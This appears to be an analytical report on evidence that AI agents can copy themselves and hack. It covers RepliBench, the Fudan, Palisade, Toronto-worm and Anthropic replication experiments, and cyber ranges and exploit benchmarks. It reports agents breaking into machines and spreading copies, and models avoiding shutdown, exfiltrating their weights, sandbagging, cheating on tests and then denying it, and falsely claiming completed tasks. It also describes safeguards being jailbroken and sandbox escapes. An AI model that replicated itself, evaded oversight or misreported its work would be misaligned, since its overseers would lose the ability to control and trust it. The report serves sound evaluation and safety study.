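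Many agents could make copies, but not ones that lasted. Fourteen of the 21 versions never completed the final step. Mistral Small 3.1 made new copies in every trial but always failed, because it kept adding them to the service that was shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had the highest success rate, at 70 per cent. In one of its failures, it set up a stable new service, wrongly treated the continuing losses in the old one as a sign that it had not finished, and started another.

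This is one of the few component tests in which an opponent removes the copies, but the opponent was weak because it followed a fixed rule and did not search for services the agent had moved. Although Liu and colleagues used newer models such as GPT-5.2 elsewhere in the update, they ran this test on the mid-2025 models, so its low scores are poor evidence about late-2026 models.

### Why a failed test may not show inability

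Agents may fail these tests for reasons other than lack of skill. The institute saw several kinds of "task avoidance" in the RepliBench runs. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. Others refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical. Some handed in incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to.

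Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated check of more than 2,700 records of past test runs. The check found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. This is some reassurance about those models, but the check covered only what they wrote and did.

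The institute also told models to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag", and checked whether it could detect this. For small models, detectors that examine a model's internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks. Both these detectors and monitors that read the model's output became less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with outside tools. Tests of self-replication need agents that use tools in this way, so sandbagging may be hardest to detect in the tests where evaluators most need to rule it out.

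Weak harnesses also lower scores. In late 2024, the best outside harnesses raised average success on a set of software problems by almost 40 per cent over the best model in a basic harness, though the gap later narrowed. The institute says it may be underestimating models because it often cannot train them further, does not give them as much computing time as possible and does not always build a harness for the task. An attacker with an open-weight model could do all three.

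Failure at one skill also matters less if an agent can work around it. The institute concluded from the failed identity checks that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help, but the same models could already handle cryptocurrency.

### Why a passed test may not show ability

Simulated services can make a task easier than the real one. A simulated cloud provider can ask for email and text-message codes, but it may have no staff who investigate odd payments or close the account a week later. Failing the easier version is fairly strong evidence that an agent cannot do the real task, provided it was trying and had a good harness, but passing may show only that it can follow a sign-up process.

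In component tests, the evaluator also does part of the planning for the agent by choosing the task, preparing the machine and deciding when the run is over. In a complete run, the agent would have to work out what to do next and deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. An agent that does this badly could score high on every component test and still fail to replicate.

Models may also cheat on these tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Those tasks did not test replication, but a model that took a shortcut in RepliBench could get credit for a skill it did not have.

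In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might lead to a loss of control. They judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because they had only two studies of it, which pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is, and covers models only up to mid-2025.

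None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be impossible to fix responsibly for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test would create the danger it is meant to measure. Researchers can still have an agent attempt the whole sequence in a closed network, as Air and colleagues did. This shows whether the agent can connect the steps, even if the machines and defences are unrealistic.

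## Experiments in which models copied themselves

Since late 2024, researchers have also had agents attempt self-replication from start to finish in one run. In the successful runs, an agent got a model working on a second machine without human help. The experiments differ in how much of the work the researchers did beforehand, and in whether the agent copied its own model or a different one.

### The Fudan University studies

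Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in 90 per cent.

Three months later, the group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They put a range of open-weight models into one harness, which gave them 32 systems, and ran ten trials of each. They asked the agent to replicate but did not explain how. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to requests, so that it would keep working if someone switched the original off. Eleven of the 32 systems managed this.

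The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights, which can run on a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to copy themselves, since ten trials are too few to rule out a low success rate. A model that could copy itself one time in ten would fail all ten trials about 35 per cent of the time.

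These results seemed to contradict what AI companies had reported. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the task and concluded that the models posed little risk of replicating. Pan and colleagues point out that even the most capable models they tested ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public scoreboards, so weaker models had apparently completed the whole task while stronger ones were failing parts of it. In April 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues, who developed RepliBench, still found no credible threat of self-replication from the models they tested.

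Pan and colleagues suspect that the harnesses explain the different results, because the companies had published too little about theirs for anyone to repeat the tests. But the Fudan task was also easier in one important respect. The paper defines self-replication as making a copy on a device that the system "has access to", and in the experiments that device was a separate environment on the same physical server. The agents had to make a plan and cope with missing software, but they did not have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it. Air and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier work on self-replication, and it is the main reason to read the Fudan results narrowly.

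The objection matters less for an agent that can rent a server, because it would then be in much the same position as the Fudan agents. The studies show that quite modest systems can install the model, but not whether those systems could have obtained somewhere to install it.

The Fudan researchers also tried three harder scenarios. In one, the new environment had missing software, a restricted network and too little disk space. In another, they told the agent to avoid being shut down. In the third, nobody told the agent to replicate, but while working on an unrelated task it came across signs that people meant to shut it down. They saw at least one success in each scenario, which shows that the behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

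### Palisade Research adds a break-in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research published an experiment in which the agent had to gain access to another machine itself. A typical run used two machines on an isolated network. The agent started on one, and the other ran a web application that the researchers had written with a single, easily exploited weakness. They told the agent which machine to attack but not what the weakness was, and instructed it to break in and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there.

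| Model | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Other runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
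| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 42 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which is the right choice for measuring capability. This makes a large difference for some models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, which refused so often that it produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of all its runs. Developers of closed models can hope that their models will keep refusing, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

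The Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves because their weights stayed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The researchers instead gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate therefore measures how often it could break into a weak server and get Qwen running there. If the new copy then attacked another machine, it would have only the abilities of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19 per cent of its own runs. Air and colleagues present the Claude and GPT results as an estimate of what open-weight models will do as they approach the level of the best closed ones.

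The Claude models could break in but had trouble getting a copy to run. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, so a test of the break-in alone would have given it a perfect score, but it got a working copy in only two, mostly because it failed to move the weights across. Opus 4.5 also took control every time and moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of its copies answered a request. Nearly all the improvement between May 2025 and February 2026 was therefore in installing a large model and keeping it running.

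Qwen3.6-27B took control of the target in 28 of 48 runs, and 16 of those 28 ended with a working copy.

Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the break-in to transfers that timed out and to agents reaching the limit on how much text they can handle at once, "rather than capability limits". That is a little generous, because an agent that runs out of room halfway through a task has failed it, at least in that harness. But a better harness might well fix these faults, and the researchers had neither trained any model for the task nor tuned the harness to a particular one, so the success rates are probably below what a determined person could get.

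The targets, however, were poorly defended, with no firewall for the web application, no limits on repeated requests and no monitoring for intruders. Each one also held login details where real applications rarely keep them, and had enough disk space and a suitable processor for the model. Air and colleagues say their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and their results are better evidence about that than about attacks on defended systems. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had dropped replication from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

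### Copies that make further copies

Palisade also tested whether copies could copy themselves again. In one set of runs, the researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful copy and started an attack on a new target from there. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of first-stage runs, 9 per cent of second-stage runs and 6 per cent of third-stage runs. With one attempt at each stage, an agent would get through all three about once in a thousand tries. The copies had more trouble setting up the next model. Worse hacking does not seem to explain the falling rate, since the copies took control of the second target in 94 per cent of runs.

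A second demonstration used no saved states. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B once on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness. The chain passed through the three targets in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the technology news site The Decoder reports an average of about 50 minutes for each successful step. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

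This is the clearest case so far of a model copying its own weights through a series of machines it had broken into. But it is a single chain with no reported success rate, and the researchers had arranged the next target for every copy.

The 33 per cent success rate for Qwen3.6-27B gives a rough idea of how such chains would usually go. If each copy makes one attempt and succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of new copies in a chain before it ends is:

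$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 1/3$ this is 0.5, so most chains would end at the first step. If each copy could make four attempts, it would leave 1.3 successors on average, and the population would grow. A copy's running time can therefore matter as much as its skill, because it limits the number of attempts.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI-driven worm spreads over a longer period in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, and people could stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks used. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that used an open-weight model to choose its attacks as it spread. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines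 that they had set up with common, real-world weaknesses.

Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies in any run was seven generations. The model was small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, and earlier researchers had largely dismissed the idea that models of that size posed this kind of threat. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their harness, which supplied technical knowledge that the model lacked.

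The 61.8 per cent figure is based on copies of the agent, some of which had no model of their own. Machines with suitable processors ran the weights, while smaller devices ran only the agent and sent their requests to those machines. Under the strict definition, a replica must have the weights on the new machine, so only some of the copies qualify. Copies on smaller devices would have stopped working if they had lost access to every machine that could run the model.

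Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining threats of this kind are "no longer theoretical". Their worm ran on the machines it had taken over and did not need a company's model. But in the reported tests, it had a week on a network where no one tried to remove it, and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. The results therefore do not show how it would have done against people looking for it.

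### Anthropic's household devices

All these experiments relied on data-centre processors, which few machines on the internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether a model could copy itself without such processors. They cite the Toronto worm as earlier evidence that agents can spread copies of model weights, and they report three main experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

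In the first experiment, a model with 9 billion weights managed to get a model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. Small models also got better at setting themselves up when they could leave notes for later copies. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This is a modest form of adaptation, since the notes improved while the weights stayed the same.

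The second experiment was about running a larger model on very cheap machines. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each, connected them and split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. The model had 26 billion weights, far too many for the 4 gigabytes of memory in any one box. It ran, at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a thousand of them make roughly a page and a half of text:

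$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{0.39 \text{ tokens per second}} \approx 2{,}564 \text{ seconds} \approx 43 \text{ minutes}$$

An agent that wrote a thousand tokens for each action would need about three days to take a hundred actions, and longer if reading the results also took time. That is too slow for most work but perhaps fast enough for a program nobody has noticed. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. The experiment shows that the hardware can run the model, but it did not test replication, because people had bought and connected the boxes.

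The third experiment did involve copying. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet, and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

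With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 38 and 96 per cent. Two of the limits that Zhou and Freeman state are more serious than the small sample. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and the model it left running on each device must have been a smaller one.

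### Whether this is self-replication

The Anthropic post drew quick criticism, much of it about that third experiment. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that the tests showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He noted that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines were open to anyone. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

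Kurtzer is right that the Anthropic experiment required no hacking, because the devices had no login. His objection does not apply to Palisade's experiment or the Toronto worm, in which the agents did have to break in, though only to machines with weaknesses the researchers had put there. Household devices with poor security also exist outside laboratories, but the Anthropic test cannot show what share of real devices an agent could enter.

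The complaint about agency is that models may not try to replicate unless told to. In all the main results here, the agents had been instructed to replicate. A criminal releasing a worm would give the same instruction, so the complaint matters little for that threat. It matters more for the idea of a model that replicates on its own initiative, for which the evidence is thin and mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training the rate was 0.5 per cent. They also note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.

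Whether these experiments showed self-replication depends on what has to be copied. If the new machine must hold the same weights that directed the copying, the Fudan successes qualify, as do Palisade's Qwen runs and the Toronto worm's copies on machines that could run the model, but the GLM-5.2 result and Palisade's results for Claude and GPT do not. The GLM-5.2 result would qualify under a looser definition, which requires only that a worm's program and some working model arrive together. But the devices could have kept spreading the worm without the directing server only if the smaller models on them could take over its job, and small models failed at that job in the same tests.

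Zhou and Freeman agree with their critics that we "don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They warn that small models could reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. The experiments support the starting point of that forecast, since small models could not yet complete the cycle, even with open devices and an explicit instruction. This is fairly good evidence that, in October 2026 and with that harness, they could not have done it on harder devices.

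Saxton ran a more modest experiment, putting a model with 1 billion weights on the small computer that controls some of the devices in the writer's house. The model followed the rules it had been given, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. It was much smaller than any model Anthropic was worried about, but the result fairly represents what the cheapest hardware could run at the time.

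### Copies that nobody tried to remove

By late 2026, developers could no longer assume that language models were unable to copy themselves. An open-weight model that fits on one data-centre processor can install itself on a second machine, and can sometimes break into that machine first if it is weakly protected. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 had failed at much simpler tasks. The experiments show less about closed models, because none of the closed-model agents had access to its own weights.

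Much less is known about how long the copies would last. The Fudan trials had time limits, which were two hours for the largest models, and Palisade ended its chain after less than three hours. The Toronto worm ran for seven days, the longest of these experiments. No copy had to earn money or replace a machine that its owner had taken back. The Fudan trials in which agents avoided a shutdown came closest to testing survival, but they took place in a small environment that the researchers controlled.

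Copies of a model are also quite easy to notice. Qwen3.5-122B and its files take up about 119 gigabytes, and running a language model keeps a processor busy. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could in principle detect such signs, but point out that large transfers and busy processors are normal at companies that run AI. Either would be unusual on a household television box.

Zhou and Freeman argue that people would struggle to get rid of a replicator on household devices, since no single switch controls them all. Owners could still unplug or reset their own devices, though, and this could stop a replicator that spreads slowly. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, cleaning about a fifth of them each day would stop the growth. A model split across many devices would be even more fragile. If each of 15 boxes were switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time,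 independently of the others, all 15 would be available together only 46 per cent of the time, so the model would need spare boxes to keep running. These experiments did not measure how often owners would clean or unplug an infected device, and many owners would probably not notice anything wrong.

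## Tests of hacking ability

The copying experiments used targets that were easy to break into, so they are weak evidence of how well models can hack. Evaluators test hacking separately, with exercises that range from short puzzles to simulated attacks on whole company networks.

Early models did badly on hacking puzzles. A typical puzzle is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models completed just over 10 per cent of its apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience, in early 2024 and half of them by late 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's newest model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

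AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. The length of the tasks that models could complete in about half of attempts grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months. Growth has since sped up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's later estimates are consistent with METR's finding that the length of software engineering tasks models can complete has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024.

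### Finding flaws, exploiting them and crossing networks

An attack usually has several stages, and most tests cover only one. The attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that someone could misuse, and an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

OSS-Fuzz, a test that Anthropic built, mainly measures the ability to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the model gets one of about 830 entry points into open-source programs and no hint about where a flaw might be. It gets some credit for crashing the program through a memory error, and more for taking control of it. CyberGym is easier, because the model gets a description of a known flaw and only has to trigger it.

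Exploit tests give the model a known flaw and measure how well it can exploit it. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the flawed version and the fix, and can earn up to 16 "flags" for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. ExploitGym covers 869 known flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets credit only if it runs its own code on the target and retrieves a secret. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they attacked Hugging Face.

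A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. The model has to move from machine to machine until it reaches a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment.

A model that is good at finding flaws may be poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered the intended flaw in 78.1 per cent of CyberGym tasks, and Mythos 5 did so in 83.8 per cent. But when Anthropic gave both models a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 88.4 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely got further.

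Skill at writing exploits is also a poor predictor of how well a model can attack a network. Mythos Preview captured 69 per cent of the available flags on ExploitBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 34 per cent. Yet both completed around 22 of the 32 steps on AISI's main range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is probably because AISI built its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who can use those has less need for difficult exploits, but has to keep track of a long plan.

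### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* page lists a study that tested seven language models on two ranges that AISI built. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

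Newer models got further on the company network. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps when AISI tested it in April 2026. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16.

Models also made more progress when given more computing time, which AISI measured in tokens. It allowed up to 100 million tokens in one attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A score on a range therefore depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows as well as the model's skill. A model that fails with 10 million tokens might succeed with 100 million, and an attacker could pay for the extra tokens.

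Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10. These rates are rough because each is based on so few attempts. For example, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent.

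In a long chain, a small gain in reliability can produce a large change in the result. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each one right 96.3 per cent of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4 per cent of the time to finish six:

$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30 \qquad\qquad 0.984^{32} \approx 0.60$$

This may help explain why full solutions appeared so suddenly. A model can improve at every step for a long time without ever finishing.

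Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range in April, but AISI noted that it had got stuck among the ordinary office computers, before the industrial part of the range, so the failure was not evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI also tested an early form of Mythos 5, which did not complete the range, and drew no strong conclusion from that failure.

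AISI then made the networks harder to attack. "Doing Life" resembles The Last Ones but has anti-virus software on every machine, no outdated communication methods, and signed network traffic that an attacker cannot alter in transit. By June 2026, no model had completed it, though the best attempts had reached step 21 of 23.

Newer models soon overcame that limit on hardened networks, whose owners have closed off the usual weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation of whether models could mount novel attacks on a hardened company network, in AISI's most demanding range. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that AISI used for comparison, failed every test, although on average it had come close to completing The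 Last Ones.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models trailed frontier models by about four months on short tasks and seven on the ranges, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI gives the range figure less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios. If the seven-month gap stayed constant, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's April level by about November 2026, but AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

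### Anthropic's scores from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure it, so Anthropic had the model search for zero-days and build exploits for them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the difference.

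Since June, Anthropic has released each of its strongest models in two versions with the same weights. The public version, Fable, has safeguards that pass risky security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The Mythos version has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on the Mythos versions with safeguards off. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 continues the series into September.

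| Model | OSS-Fuzz: crashed the program | OSS-Fuzz: targets with top score | Firefox: full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The last three models are almost equal at finding flaws but differ greatly in how well they exploit them. Opus 5 is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically for hacking, so its scores probably reflect general improvement.

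On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 of the 16 flags and Mythos 5.1 captured 12.61, in runs where the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Across runs with and without that prompting, Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410, or 54 per cent. It also beat Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, although the same model that wrote each exploit also judged whether it used the intended flaw.

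Mythos 5.1's score of 98 per cent on Firefox shows that it can reliably do one part of an attack on a browser. The result is less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic supplied the crashes, Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain an attacker who had got that far.

Anthropic rates the risk of cyberattack in two tiers. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known methods of attack, but large operations still need human input. A Tier 2 model can run operations entirely on its own, developing new methods and adapting to keep its access. Anthropic placed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. It said Mythos 5.1 was "getting closer to Tier 2" because it was completing more tasks autonomously. However, the model had not yet shown novel offensive capability.

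### OpenAI's models and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a High and a Critical level for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

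OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. Both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, are also rated Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

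GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated because the model could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and exploited a different old one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tests from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the tests.

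The 100 per cent is also not comparable with Mythos 5.1's 54 per cent. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt succeeded, whereas the 54 per cent counts single runs. A model that succeeded in 54 per cent of independent attempts at every flaw would do almost as well as Astra under OpenAI's scoring:

$$1 - (1 - 0.54)^5 \approx 0.98$$

Mythos 5.1's failures probably cluster on the hardest flaws, so its score would be lower than that. Still, the counting method could account for much of the gap.

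Astra scored lower on ExploitGym, at 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program operates without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of its challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination is less of a worry on SRE-Bench because its 262 challenges come from 19 privately written programs.

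OpenAI also tested whether its models could break through software similar to what it uses in its own sandboxes. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. These programs are only the first layer of containment, and OpenAI says its security does not depend on them. The result is still evidence about whether an agent could escape a test environment, as well as whether it could break into someone else's system.

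The most direct evidence for the Critical rating came from longer trials on widely used software. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. In 29 hours, it built an attack on a hardened browser that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra found zero-days in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

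Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reached a more restrained conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found severe zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular still judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

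The two findings can both be right, because OpenAI and Irregular used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But OpenAI's threshold refers to many hardened systems, and its published account describes full attacks on two. Those attacks show that a model can exploit well-protected software without guidance, but they are weaker evidence of how many such systems a model could break into.

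### When evaluators stopped ruling out autonomous attacks

AISI stopped ruling out autonomous attacks on weak networks in April 2026, after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but would not say the same of well-defended ones. The judgement about hardened targets changed with OpenAI's announcement on 7 August and the browser and operating-system trials it later published.

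Anthropic's ratings did not change in the same way. Its Tier 2 requires novel methods and an attacker that adapts to keep its access, whereas a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting zero-days alone. A model could therefore be Critical at OpenAI and Tier 1 at Anthropic, so the different labels do not show that Astra was the better hacker.

Once a model is capable of harmful hacking, its developer has to rely on safeguards to prevent it. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model was released. Within a few hours, the testers found a way to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. In a public contest to defeat similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, each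 on only one of the simpler tasks.

### Flaws that people directed models to find

Models have also found serious flaws in real software under human direction. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the makers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, had rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after examining the software with OpenAI and Google models.

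AISI had a similar experience when its staff used several models to look for weaknesses in one of its own cloud systems. AISI reports that one model found a route that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The route combined five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in computing.

Both cases are more realistic than a benchmark because nobody had planted these flaws for a model to find, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy. OpenAI notes that in most work of this kind a person chooses where to look, contributes ideas and keeps the agent from wasting time on dead ends. It withheld that help in the Astra trials so that it could separate the model's ability from the expert's.

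### The gap between test networks and defended ones

AISI's published ranges were small and had no active defenders. Where they had software to detect intruders, it recorded suspicious activity but nobody acted on it. Models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they could try one approach after another until something worked. A company's security team might block an intruder after the first alarm.

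Even moderately good defenders could make a large difference to a long attack. Suppose that they have a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps. The chance of getting through unnoticed is:

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

A model that completed 60 per cent of its runs on an unwatched network would then complete only about 12 per cent. An attacker that took fewer risks might do better, but the ranges did not reward caution, so they could not show how much better.

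Models' ability to avoid detection may also be improving more slowly than their other hacking skills. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52 per cent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. The comparison is rough because there were only 22 short challenges in total. Evasion is the skill a rogue agent would need most if people were looking for it.

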